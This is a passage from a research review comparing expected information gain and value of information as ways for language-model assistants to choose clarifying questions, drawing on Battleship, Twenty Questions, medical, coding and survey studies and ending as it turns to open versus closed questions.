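In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the captain, has to sink four ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares, using up to 15 yes/no questions and 40 shots. The other, the spotter, sees the whole board and answers the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then played as captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the spotter.

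For this game, the system first samples many boards that fit what the captain knows. It translates each candidate question into a short program and runs it on the sampled boards to find how likely a "yes" is. It assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, so no question can have an EIG above 0.531 bits. The captain can then ask the question with the highest EIG from up to ten candidates.

The targeting score in the table ranges from 0 to 1. It rises when captains hit ships and falls when they waste shots. A question is redundant if its EIG is zero.

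| Captain | Average EIG per question | Redundant questions | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 bits | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 bits | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout with EIG | 0.469 bits | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 bits | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o with EIG | 0.476 bits | 1.2% | 0.471 |

Unaided, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked less informative questions than people did. Choosing questions by expected information gain (EIG) made their questions more informative but hardly improved their play. Llama-4-Scout's questions became almost twice as informative, but its targeting score rose by only 0.026.

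These models made poor use of the answers. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to contain a ship scored 0.614, about the same as the people, who asked eight questions per game. When Grand and colleagues let a calculation choose Llama-4-Scout's shots, its score rose to 0.685 with its own questions and to 0.741 with questions chosen by EIG. Choosing questions by EIG therefore added 0.056, about twice as much as when the model chose its own shots. For GPT-4o, the benefit barely changed, from 0.021 to 0.026.

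Adding a rule for when to ask and when to shoot brought Llama-4-Scout's score to 0.764. When Grand and colleagues compared its games with other captains' games on the same boards, it beat people in 82% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

GPT-5 already played well unaided. It scored 0.716, rarely asked a redundant question, and used about eight questions per game, while the weaker models used 14 or 15. Choosing its questions by EIG changed its score to 0.698, which is not a significant difference. Sampling more candidates made its questions more informative but didn't help it sink ships. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already do something like these calculations internally.

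They also tested models on the board game Guess Who?, where players identify a character from features such as glasses or a beard. When both the questions and the guesses were chosen by calculation, Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30% to 72%, and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%.

Battleship suits this method unusually well because its rules define exactly which boards are valid, so Grand and colleagues could write a program by hand to generate them. Nobody can write a similar program for everything a user might mean by "book a restaurant for my team".

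### Has the gap narrowed?

GPT-5's results in Battleship are the best evidence that stronger models need less help. Kobalczyk and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their coding experiments. Their HumanEval results support it, since EIG added 14.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but only 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini. On APPS, however, EIG helped GPT-4o-mini more, adding 12.4 points compared with 8.9 for GPT-3.5.

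Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference. Before GPT-4o-mini asked any questions, its programs passed the hidden tests about 70% of the time on HumanEval and about 35% of the time on APPS, so it had more room to improve on APPS. But difficulty can't explain all of the difference, because GPT-3.5 with EIG ended up ahead of GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval.

Experiments with Twenty Questions give conflicting results on how much EIG helps, even for the same model. Kobalczyk and colleagues scored each method by the correct animal's rank in a list of ten guesses, with 10 points for first place. After ten questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 when it picked from five candidate questions by its own judgment and 6.8 when the pick was based on EIG. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, the same model identified 47% of animals by its own judgment and 88% with EIG.

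The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Kobalczyk and colleagues used 15 animals, gave credit for near misses, and assumed that the animal determines the answer to each question. They also chose from five questions at a time, while Choudhury and colleagues chose from 15, and a longer list gives a good method more chances to find a better question. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test as well as the model. A stronger model didn't close the gap in the larger experiment. On animals, BED-LLM improved on the simple prompt by 44 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 48 points with GPT-4o.

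The results of these four studies suggest that calculation still helped most models of the GPT-4o generation but made little difference to GPT-5 in one game. GPT-5 is the newest model that asks questions in any of the studies, so they don't show how much calculation would help later models.

### Guessing games and real requests

One objection is that guessing games are too clear-cut, because the target is definite, the answerer knows it, and most questions have a clear answer. A user who asks for a restaurant may have no definite place in mind and may give a vague answer, such as "quiet, but not too quiet".

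Choudhury and colleagues tested a case closer to this, in which the system recommends films. They had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph summarizing the taste of each of 200 real users, based on their ratings in a public dataset. A language model then played each user from the summary. The system could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and it recommended ten films after every answer. The model playing the user rated each film from 1 to 5.

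BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from a simple prompt, but the advantage was less striking than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when the system and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Choosing the question with the highest answer entropy did no better than the simple prompt.

The entropy method's failure fits the theory, since the method gives a high score to any question whose answer is hard to predict, even if the answer would be uninformative. The subtraction matters less in a guessing game, where most questions have clear answers. With vaguer subjects, a system that skips the subtraction will waste more of its questions.

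The objection is therefore strongest against methods that assume definite answers, such as even splits. EIG allows for vague answers, but the system has to use the language model to estimate how vague each answer would be.

Human spotters in Battleship answered 92.5% of questions correctly overall, but only 81.6% of vague ones, such as whether a ship is "near the center". If errors are equally likely in both directions, a yes/no question can yield at most 0.62 bits at the overall accuracy and 0.31 bits at the accuracy for vague questions. Some wrong answers were deliberate. When one captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical, the spotter said yes although it was horizontal. The captain's next shot hit a different ship, so the false answer was more helpful than the true one. A fixed error rate of 10% doesn't describe this behaviour.

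The coding experiments involve realistic requests, but they don't resolve the objection either, because their simulated user is a program that always knows the correct output and never misunderstands the question. A person who asks for code to remove duplicates might not know what it should do with an empty list, or might not have thought about it until asked.

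## When is the most informative question not the most useful one?

Expected information gain (EIG) gives a bit of information about seating the same weight as a bit about a nut allergy. The value of information (VoI) depends on how much the answer would improve the system's final action, so a less informative question can be more useful.

### From information to decisions

To calculate VoI, a system needs a list of possible actions and a number for how good each action would be under each hypothesis. For any belief, it can then find the action with the highest expected value. If V stands for that highest expected value, the VoI of a question is the average V after the answer, minus V now:

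VoI = Σ p(a) × V(belief after answer a) − V(belief now)

The system then subtracts the user's time and effort, measured in the same units, from each question's value. It asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts without asking if none is above zero.

VoI can't be negative before this subtraction, provided that the system's probabilities are consistent, because the system can always ignore the answer. If it takes the same action it would have taken without asking, it does just as well on average. It gains only if at least one possible answer would lead it to a better action. De Lara (2026) gives a compact proof in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*.

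### The restaurant example with losses

In the restaurant request, the two seating options are equally likely, and the probability that a guest has a severe nut allergy is 0.1. Suppose the team loses 1 point for the wrong seating, 20 points for booking an ordinary restaurant when a guest has the allergy, and 1 point for booking a nut-free restaurant when nobody has it, since that leaves fewer places to choose from. The total loss is the seating loss plus the allergy loss.

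If the system books without asking, it has to guess the seating, which costs 0.5 points on average. An ordinary restaurant would add 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and a nut-free one would add 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The system therefore picks a nut-free restaurant and expects to lose 1.4 points in total. The table shows what each question would change, assuming that the user knows the answer:

| Question | EIG | Expected loss after the answer | VoI | VoI minus a cost of 0.6 |
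|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors or outdoors? | 1 bit | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Any severe nut allergy? | 0.469 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Is your office's street number even? | 0 bits | 1.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

The allergy question is worth almost twice as much as the seating question, even though it provides less than half as much information. With a penalty of 0.6 per question, only the allergy question is worth asking. After the user answers it, the seating question still has a negative net value, so the system guesses the seating and makes the booking.

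The ranking also depends on whether the user knows the answer. If half of all organizers would answer "I don't know" to the allergy question, its value halves to 0.45, just below that of the seating question. With a penalty of 0.6 for asking a question, neither is worth asking, so the system books a nut-free restaurant.

Learning both facts would remove the whole loss of 1.4 points. Those 1.4 points are the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the value of finding out exactly which hypothesis is true. No question about these hypotheses can be worth more, so if every question carried a penalty of more than 1.4 points, the system could act without scoring any of them.

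Papers on clarifying questions often use the terms "expected value of perfect information" (EVPI) and "value of information" loosely. Rao and Daumé named their ranking method for forum questions after EVPI, although a single reply rarely removes all the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. This doesn't change the ranking, because the value of acting now is the same for every question.

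### Why higher stakes can leave the value unchanged

The allergy question is worth 0.9 points because the answer is probably "no", which lets the system book an ordinary restaurant instead of a nut-free one. It doesn't make the guest safer, because the system would have booked the nut-free restaurant without asking. Raising the harm from 20 points to 1,000 therefore wouldn't change the question's value.

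The value also depends on how likely the allergy is, but not in the same way as EIG does:

| Probability of an allergy | EIG | Expected loss, ordinary restaurant | Expected loss, nut-free restaurant | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 bits | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.469 bits | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1 bit | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Expected information gain peaks at a probability of 0.5, but the value of information peaks near 0.05, where the two kinds of restaurant have almost the same expected loss and it is hardest to choose between them. At 0.5, an ordinary restaurant would be too risky, so the choice is easy.

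When answers are unreliable, raising the stakes can make a question worthless. Suppose that users get the allergy question wrong 10% of the time. With a harm of 20 points, the question is still worth 0.61 points. With a harm of 100, it is worth nothing, because the system would book the nut-free restaurant whatever the user said. Even after a "no", there would be a 1.2% chance of an allergy, so the expected loss would be 1.2 points at an ordinary restaurant and just under 1 at a nut-free one.

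De Lara shows that changing a decision problem preserves or raises the value of every possible piece of information if and only if the new problem amounts to the old one plus an independent decision, with the two payoffs added together. The restaurant example has this structure because the choices of seating and kitchen are separate. If the system also had to decide whether to order a cake, the seating question would be worth at least as much as before. Adding an option to an existing choice, however, can lower the value of information. If the system found a restaurant that would let the team choose between indoor and outdoor tables on arrival, the seating question would lose all its value.

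### When the two measures agree

A question's EIG equals its VoI in one particular task. In this task, instead of booking a restaurant, the system states a probability for each hypothesis, and its reward is the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to the true one. A probability of 1 would earn 0, and a probability of 0.5 would earn −1. The system does best by stating its actual belief, and its expected reward is then minus the entropy of that belief. For the restaurant request, the expected reward is −1.469. After the seating question it would be −0.469, so the question's VoI is 1, the same as its EIG in bits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this equivalence to turn their VoI system, REVOIR, into an EIG system by changing only the reward.

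With other rewards, the value of information (VoI) equals other familiar measures. If a correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a question's VoI is its probability gain, the measure on which Nelson's hula hoop question scored zero.

David Blackwell proved in 1951 that question A is at least as useful as question B for every possible decision exactly when B's answer is a "garbled" version of A's. That is, someone who knew only A's answer could produce B's answer with the right probabilities, perhaps by adding random errors, without any further access to the truth. For example, "Which food allergies do your guests have?" is at least as useful as "Does anyone have a severe nut allergy?" if a full answer to the first includes how severe each allergy is. Likewise, a reliable answer to the nut question is at least as useful as one that is wrong 10% of the time.

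Blackwell's theorem can't rank most pairs of questions. Nobody could work out the answer about allergies from the answer about seating, or the other way round, so each question is more useful for some decisions. EIG is always consistent with Blackwell's ranking where there is one, because EIG is itself the VoI of one task, stating probabilities. But a higher EIG doesn't show that a question is more useful for any other task. The theorem also leaves out the effort of getting an answer. The full list of allergies is always at least as useful as the answer about nuts, but the organizer may have to write to every guest to get it.

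### Using VoI to decide when to stop

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the calculation into a system that needs no training. A language model assigns a probability to each possibility on a known list, then proposes a few closed questions. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. The system adds each predicted reply to the conversation, prompts the model for new probabilities, and uses them to estimate how good the best action would be after that reply. It keeps asking questions until no question would improve the expected outcome enough to justify asking it.

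They tested it on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- identifying one of 100 animals, where a correct guess earns 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a correct diagnosis earns 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given the user's five previous choices
- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request

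The main alternatives to the VoI system either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one pair of games with the same penalty per question, the method with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions to identify an animal, although the model had settled on the right answer, an alpaca, by the eighth. The VoI system would have stopped there. In the medical game, the threshold method stopped after nine questions with a confident but wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The VoI system estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, well above the penalty of 0.05, and later changed the diagnosis to constipation.

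These are GPT-4.1's combined results for the animal and disease games, which the paper calls mixed-stakes Twenty Questions, with 0.01 points deducted per question. The scores match a total of ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Method | Animals correct | Diagnoses correct | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
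| Best confidence threshold | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 |
| Ten questions | 60% | 78% | 10 | 10 | 12.70 |
| Twenty questions for animals, ten for diagnoses | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 |
| VoI | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 |

VoI clearly beat the best threshold, by 14.14 to 11.49, but it also asked more questions. Always asking the maximum number scored slightly higher than VoI because the penalty per question was so small. When the penalty rose to 0.05, VoI beat both alternatives, scoring 9.07 against 8.30 for the best fixed number and 7.84 for the best threshold. VoI also doesn't require developers to find the right threshold or fixed number by trial and error for each task and penalty.

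Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show a rival scoring higher in five. One is the result above, where asking the maximum number of questions won. Two are in online shopping at the higher cost, where the rival won by only 0.01 and 0.02. The other two are with Gemini in Twenty Questions, at costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The largest advantage they report for VoI, 1.36 points in a comparison of question costs with Gemini, is also uncertain, because another table gives an advantage of only 0.26 for the same model, game and cost.

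When the penalty for asking was 0.20, the VoI system scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, a system that asks only when the net value is positive can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The loss suggests that the system overestimated the value of its questions, though chance may have contributed. The overestimate could come from prompting the model afresh after each imagined reply, because if the model becomes more confident after any reply, every question looks valuable. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals.

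None of the methods compared with VoI chose questions by EIG, so the experiment is better evidence about when to stop asking than about which question to ask. Dong and colleagues describe timing as their main concern. The flight task comes closest to showing that VoI asked better questions, because it earned as much reward there with an average of 1.5 questions as the fixed method did with four.

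### How often the measures conflict

*Beyond Information Seeking* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared EIG and VoI directly in simulated medical conversations. The patients came from DDXPlus, a public set of synthetic medical records, and each had one of nine conditions with overlapping symptoms. The system chose its questions from a fixed list of 50, and a separate statistical model turned the answers into probabilities for the nine conditions.

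The VoI score used a loss that grew with the severity of the missed condition, from 1 point for the mildest to 3 for the most severe. The loss for declining to make a diagnosis was always 0.5. The EIG score used the same patients, questions and predicted answers.

Li and colleagues applied both scores to the same 2,000 patient states to separate the choice of question from the course of the conversation. The questions with the highest EIG lowered entropy by 0.232 on average, compared with 0.195 for the questions with the highest VoI. The VoI questions lowered expected loss by 0.090, compared with 0.081 for the EIG questions. In 11.4% of states, the scores picked different questions, and one question lowered entropy more while the other lowered expected loss more.

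This frequency applies to one set of conditions and losses. The loss from the most serious mistake was only three times the loss from the least serious one, whereas the losses in the restaurant example differ by a factor of 20. Conflicts would probably be more common if the losses were more uneven and less common if they were equal.

Li and colleagues then trained small language models to pick the questions that rated highest on each score, and had them question 1,000 new patients. Two-thirds of these patients had a condition in the more severe half of the scale. The model trained on EIG missed 6.5% of the severe cases (about 43 patients), while the one trained on VoI missed 4.6% (about 30). The VoI model was also more accurate overall, at 93.2% compared with 91.2%, and asked 0.14 more questions per conversation. They repeated the training three times, and in one of the three runs the difference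 in missed severe cases could have been due to chance.

The advantage shrank in a test that used only one of the training runs and made both models ask the same number of questions. The VoI model missed about three fewer severe cases than the EIG model with ten questions and about four fewer with 15, but ten more with only one question. VoI should work best when one question remains, since its formula treats every question as the last. The one-question result may reflect how well the small models learned to imitate the scores, or it may arise because the loss also counts mild cases and refusals to diagnose.

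Another comparison used VoI with equal losses for all mistakes. That model missed 6.9% of severe cases, slightly more than the EIG model in the same training run, while the version with severity weights missed 4.4%. So the improvement came from the weights, and scoring questions by their value to the decision didn't reduce missed severe cases without them.

### Fewer questions for similar answers

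Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared VoI with EIG on ambiguous factual questions, where the right answer depends on what the user has in mind. REVOIR considers five possible user intentions and five candidate questions. For each pair, it simulates the user's reply, drafts a final answer based on it, and has a language model rate the draft, so it doesn't need a fixed list of actions. It penalizes a question only when the reading and writing involved exceed a word limit that the user sets, and the penalty grows with the excess length.

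The EIG version differs from REVOIR only in its reward. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the most generous word limits, it asked an average of 9.1 questions and scored 0.536 out of 1 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The EIG version kept asking as long as it could narrow down the user's intention, even when its answer was no longer improving. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two had similar correctness scores, but REVOIR again asked fewer questions.

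The gains in correctness were small, and plain prompting did almost as well as REVOIR. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions when it reasoned in writing before each move, while REVOIR scored 0.544 with 4.0. Scores had little room to rise, since even a system that saw the correct answer and reworded it scored only 0.619. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with people on 41 of 57. The best-supported conclusion from this test is that VoI needed fewer questions than EIG.

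REVOIR had a clearer lead in a simulated kitchen, where it prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. This test didn't include a version that scored questions by EIG, so the lead could come from how REVOIR tracks preferences rather than from its scoring rule.

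The same calculation can be used to estimate the value of acting first and letting the user object. A correction also provides information, and sometimes takes the user less effort than answering a question. If the organizer sees the booking before Thursday, a wrong guess about seating is easy to fix, so asking about it is less valuable. But an organizer who doesn't know about the allergy won't correct a booking at an ordinary restaurant. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the answers to factual questions, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B needed fewer questions and corrections combined than the number of questions it had needed without corrections, while the other methods needed more.

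### Weighting information by importance

*SAILOR*, which questions users about missing numbers in optimization problems, takes a middle course between EIG and VoI. A factory manager might ask for the cheapest production plan without giving the cost of overtime. *SAILOR* has a language model guess the missing number, then varies the guess and solves the problem again each time to see how much the result moves. This produces an importance s between 0 and 1, and the score of a question is:

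Score = expected fall in entropy × (0.5 + 0.5 × s)

The weight can at most double a question's score relative to another's. In the restaurant example, doubling the allergy question's EIG would bring it to 0.938 bits, which is still less than the seating question's 1 bit, so the ranking wouldn't change.

Importance in this sense also differs from value for a decision. The largest part of s measures how much the optimal cost or profit changes, not whether the best plan changes. For example, a fixed delivery charge that applies to every plan could change the total cost a lot without affecting which plan is cheapest. The charge would have high importance but zero VoI for choosing a plan.

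Across seven sets of problems, the full system matched the correct optimal value in 66.4% of cases on average, compared with 66.1% without the importance weights. The weights lowered the result on three of the seven sets, and the released software turns them off by default. This is weak evidence against weighting by importance, because the order of questions had little chance to affect the results. The system could ask up to 30 questions, most problems had only a few missing numbers, and the simulated user revealed the exact number whichever form of question the system used. The system could therefore usually ask about every missing number, so it had little need to ask about the important ones first.

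### Where the losses come from

The strongest objection to VoI is that someone has to put a number on how bad each mistake is. The numbers in the restaurant example are invented. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal, and the medical study by Li and colleagues set the most severe mistake at three times the mildest. Real users don't say how many minutes of typing they would accept to avoid a table outdoors. If the numbers are wrong, the calculation can favour the wrong question while looking more precise than it is.

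Rough estimates of the losses are often enough. Multiplying all the losses and the penalty for asking by the same factor doesn't change which question is best or whether to ask it. With the other losses fixed and a user who can answer reliably, the allergy question beats the seating question as long as the loss from an undetected allergy is more than 5 points and the loss from the wrong seating is less than 1.8. The first condition is easy to accept, and the second only requires that the wrong seating be less than twice as bad as an unnecessary nut-free restaurant. The penalty for asking needs a more careful estimate because it determines whether the system asks at all. Both questions are worth asking at a penalty of 0.4, only one is at 0.6, and neither is at 1.

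Using expected information gain (EIG) still involves a choice of losses, because it amounts to choosing a logarithmic reward, under which a bit of information about seating is worth the same as a bit about allergies. This is often harmless in a guessing game, but when one mistake is much worse than another, even a crude estimate of the losses is likely to be closer to what the user cares about than EIG is.

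### Looking only one question ahead

These VoI systems evaluate each question as if they had to act right after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this is short-sighted. It can hurt VoI more than EIG, because VoI assigns no value to partial progress.

In the allergy example with a harm of 100 points and a 10% error rate, a single "no" doesn't lower the probability of an allergy enough to change the booking, so the question has a VoI of zero. Suppose the system could also ask whether any guest carries an adrenaline injector, and that this would reveal the allergy with the same error rate and independent errors. Two answers of "no" would lower the probability of an allergy to about 0.14%, which is low enough to book an ordinary restaurant. The two questions are therefore worth 0.63 points together, although each is worth nothing alone. A system that uses VoI and looks only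 one question ahead would never ask either of them. EIG gives each question a positive score of 0.211 bits, so a system using EIG could ask both and make a better booking.

A system could deal with this by scoring pairs of questions as well as single ones, or by using EIG to break ties when every question has a VoI of zero. But breaking ties this way would also lead the system to ask informative questions that can never affect the outcome.

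### Asking with no decision in view

VoI also requires a decision, and some conversations don't involve one. An oral historian recording someone's memories isn't choosing between actions, and a journalist may not yet know what the story is. De Lima and Yang argue that classical VoI doesn't directly cover such interviews, because a discovery can be worth pursuing before anyone knows how it will be used. EIG also fits poorly when there is no fixed set of hypotheses to narrow down.

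One alternative is to let a language model judge what is worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang tested how consistent such judgments are across 11 models. They paired each of 142 short arguments on controversial topics with 71 possible interview goals. For every pair, they measured the probability that each model would answer "yes" when asked whether the argument was worth pursuing for that goal.

The models agreed in the obvious cases. All 11 gave at least 0.84 to an argument about multi-party political systems when the goal concerned adopting such a system. When the goal was to discuss opposing collectivism, three models gave the same argument at least 0.97, while the three Qwen models gave it zero or close to it. Across all the pairs, most correlations between two models' scores fell between 0.2 and 0.6. An interviewer built on one model would therefore follow different leads from one built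 on another, and without a decision at the end, there is no outcome for judging which asked the better questions.

The objection is weaker for most requests to an assistant, because they end in a booking, a program or an answer. Even the recruiter in De Lima and Yang's example eventually has to decide whom to hire.

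## Should a question offer answers to choose from or be left open?

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or a list of options, while an open question lets users answer in their own words. Most systems that calculate the value of their questions ask closed ones because these are much easier to score, but that doesn't show that closed questions get more information from users.

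### Why calculation favours closed questions

Expected information gain (EIG) and the value of information (VoI) are both averages over the possible answers, so calculating either one requires a list of those answers and the probability of each. A closed question already lists the answers, so the system only needs their probabilities.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that makes full use of this to learn which news articles a person likes. A language model first lists ten features that an article might have, such as whether it discusses science. Each question then describes two imaginary articles with two features each and asks which the person would prefer. There are 45 ways to pick two features from ten, which makes 990 different pairs of articles, and every pair has only two possible answers. The system can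 therefore search the whole set for the question with the highest EIG. The language model then only has to put that question into words.

An open question has no such list of answers. A system can simulate replies, but users can word the same wish in many ways ("outside, please" or "somewhere with a garden"). Suppose the system considers an irrelevant question in the restaurant example. It simulates one reply for each of the four hypotheses, and the replies happen to be worded differently. If it treats each wording as a separate answer, every reply seems to identify one hypothesis, and the question gets an EIG of 1.469 bits instead of zero. To avoid this error, the system has to group replies by meaning or judge how well each reply fits every hypothesis. BED-LLM avoids the problem by asking only questions with fixed answers.

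### How much an answer can carry

If the user picks one of k options, the answer can carry at most log₂ k bits. It reaches that maximum only if all the options are equally likely and the user answers reliably. If the user can tick any combination of k options, there are 2ᵏ possible answers and the maximum is k bits.

| Format | Possible answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three options | 3 | 1.585 bits |
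| One of four options | 4 | 2 bits |
| One of five options | 5 | 2.322 bits |
| Any of four options | 16 | 4 bits |

The format of an open question sets no such limit, but no question can yield more information about the listed hypotheses than the system's uncertainty about them, which is 1.469 bits in the restaurant example. A closed question with four options, one for each combination of seating and allergy, would be enough to resolve all of that uncertainty.

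The main advantage of an open question is that it can reveal a wish the system never listed. Suppose one team in 20 includes a wheelchair user, half of the restaurants the system might book have steps at the door, and booking one of those for such a team loses 20 points. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 points, as much as the system loses by guessing the seating. But none of the system's hypotheses covers access, so neither EIG nor VoI would lead it to ask about that. Asking "Is there anything else the restaurant needs to have?" could reveal the need.

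A developer could add wheelchair access to the list, but teams may also need high chairs, a halal kitchen, parking or a private room. If ten such needs each applied to 5% of teams independently, 40% of teams would have at least one. A single open question covers all ten, including any the developer didn't think of.

However, users mention only what comes to mind. Suppose that 30% of organizers who have an allergic guest forget to say so when the question is open, and that nobody reports an allergy that doesn't exist. The answer then gives 0.278 bits of information about the allergy, compared with 0.469 bits for the direct question. With the losses from the restaurant example, the answer's value for the allergy decision falls from 0.9 points to 0.3, because silence no longer means that nobody has an allergy.

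### Evidence in favour of options

Good options take some work to construct. Socrates, a system described in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), starts with many candidate programs that all fit the user's examples. It looks for a situation in which the candidates behave differently, groups them by what they would do there, and merges the groups until at most four remain. A language model then describes each group's behaviour in plain words. For instance, if a table contains several rows for the same user, the options might be to return one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record.

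Every candidate program has to fit exactly one option. Socrates favours groupings that keep the largest group small. If the largest of four groups contains 15 of the 50 candidates, any answer eliminates at least 70% of the 50. Socrates also penalizes complicated wording.

Barnaby and colleagues tested these questions on 18 computer science students. The alternative was a question that showed an input and asked for the correct output, which might mean typing out a table or picking out objects in a photograph. These are the percentages of questions that the students answered correctly:

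| Task | Multiple choice | Giving the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Transforming nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching for images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The students were 24 percentage points more accurate with multiple choice, a relative improvement of 38%. They also took 48 seconds per question instead of 56, although the time difference was statistically significant only for tables.

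This is good evidence that choosing a described behaviour is easier than working out an example by hand. Neither format let the students explain what they wanted in their own words, so the result isn't evidence against open questions. The intended program was also always on the list of candidates, which gave the options an advantage they would rarely have with real requests.

Some evidence about how many options to offer comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which sometimes shows a clarifying question in a panel with two to five answers to click on. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed two collections of these panels, MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo, in which people had rated the questions as good, fair or bad. The table gives the share rated good. The MIMICS figures leave out unrated panels, which the published scores appear to include in their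 totals.

| Options in the panel | MIMICS | MIMICS-Duo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 65% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 63% | 84% |
| 5 | 47% | 85% |

Panels with two options did worst in both collections, while three options did best in one and five in the other. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that two options rarely cover everything a searcher might mean. That is plausible for a search like "monitor", which has many meanings, but much less so for a question like "Indoors or outdoors?", where two options cover nearly every answer.

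The comparison is also limited because nobody assigned the number of options at random, so the panels with two options may have accompanied searches that were harder to clarify. The MIMICS-Duo ratings cover only 22 distinct questions, so a few badly worded ones could have had a large effect. Results from such small samples are unstable. For example, raters never judged "What are you trying to do?" to be good in MIMICS but always did in MIMICS-Duo.

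### What survey research adds

Survey researchers have argued about open and closed questions since at least the 1940s. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo et al., 2025) reviews this work and reports that the choice of options, their order and their layout can influence the answer, sometimes leading people away from the correct one. Open questions avoid this, but they take more thought and time, especially on a phone.

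Open questions also produce fewer usable answers. Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira (2022), in *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys*, cite studies that link open questions to more skipped questions and more abandoned surveys. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, note that some people type gibberish to get past open questions.

Baburajan and colleagues also ran their own comparison, asking 3,002 people in the United States about self-driving cars. One group rated statements on a five-point scale, another typed answers to open questions, and a third answered two open questions before the ratings. Statistical models based on the ratings were better at predicting whether people would choose a self-driving car for their commute. But the researchers analysed the typed answers with topic modelling, which sorts texts by the words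 that tend to occur together. A current language model can capture much more of a sentence's meaning, so the result may reflect the limits of the software more than a weakness of open questions.

*Contextual Response Interpretation for Automated Structured Interviews* (Sahijwani, Dhole and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful comparison for clarification. In the study, 139 people answered a multiple-choice questionnaire about skin and hair care twice. They first typed replies to a chatbot that asked the questions without showing any options. They then saw the same questions with the options, next to their typed replies, and picked the options that matched.

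Other people read the typed replies from a sample of 27 conversations and tried to match them to the options. They chose "None of the above" for 26% of the replies. The rate ranged from 2% for some questions to 64% for "How would you describe your natural hair?", which people can interpret in many ways. A questionnaire with only the listed options would have forced many respondents to choose an answer that didn't fit.

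The typed answers took much longer to enter and weren't always more informative. When the chatbot asked "What kind of hair day are you having today?", people tended to reply "good" or "not bad", while the questionnaire's options drew out more detail. People also often selected options that their typed replies hadn't implied. The options may have reminded them of something true they had left out, or suggested an answer they wouldn't otherwise have given. The study can't separate these explanations. Because every participant typed first, it also can't show what they would have picked if they hadn't.

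Surveys are only partly like clarifying questions. A survey respondent gains little from a careful answer, while someone asking an assistant to book a restaurant wants the right booking and so has a reason to answer carefully. Assistant users are therefore probably less likely to skip a question or type nonsense. Surveys also tend to ask many more questions. Experts choose and test the options in a good survey, whereas a language model writes its options on the spot. Options still seem likely to influence users' answers, because the effect comes from how people read a list, whoever wrote it. Survey figures on skipped and abandoned questions are a poorer guide to what assistant users will do.

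### Tests with questions from language models

Two studies had GPT-4 ask people open and closed questions, then compared how well a system could predict those people's choices. Both studies were about people's general preferences, not a detail missing from a single request.

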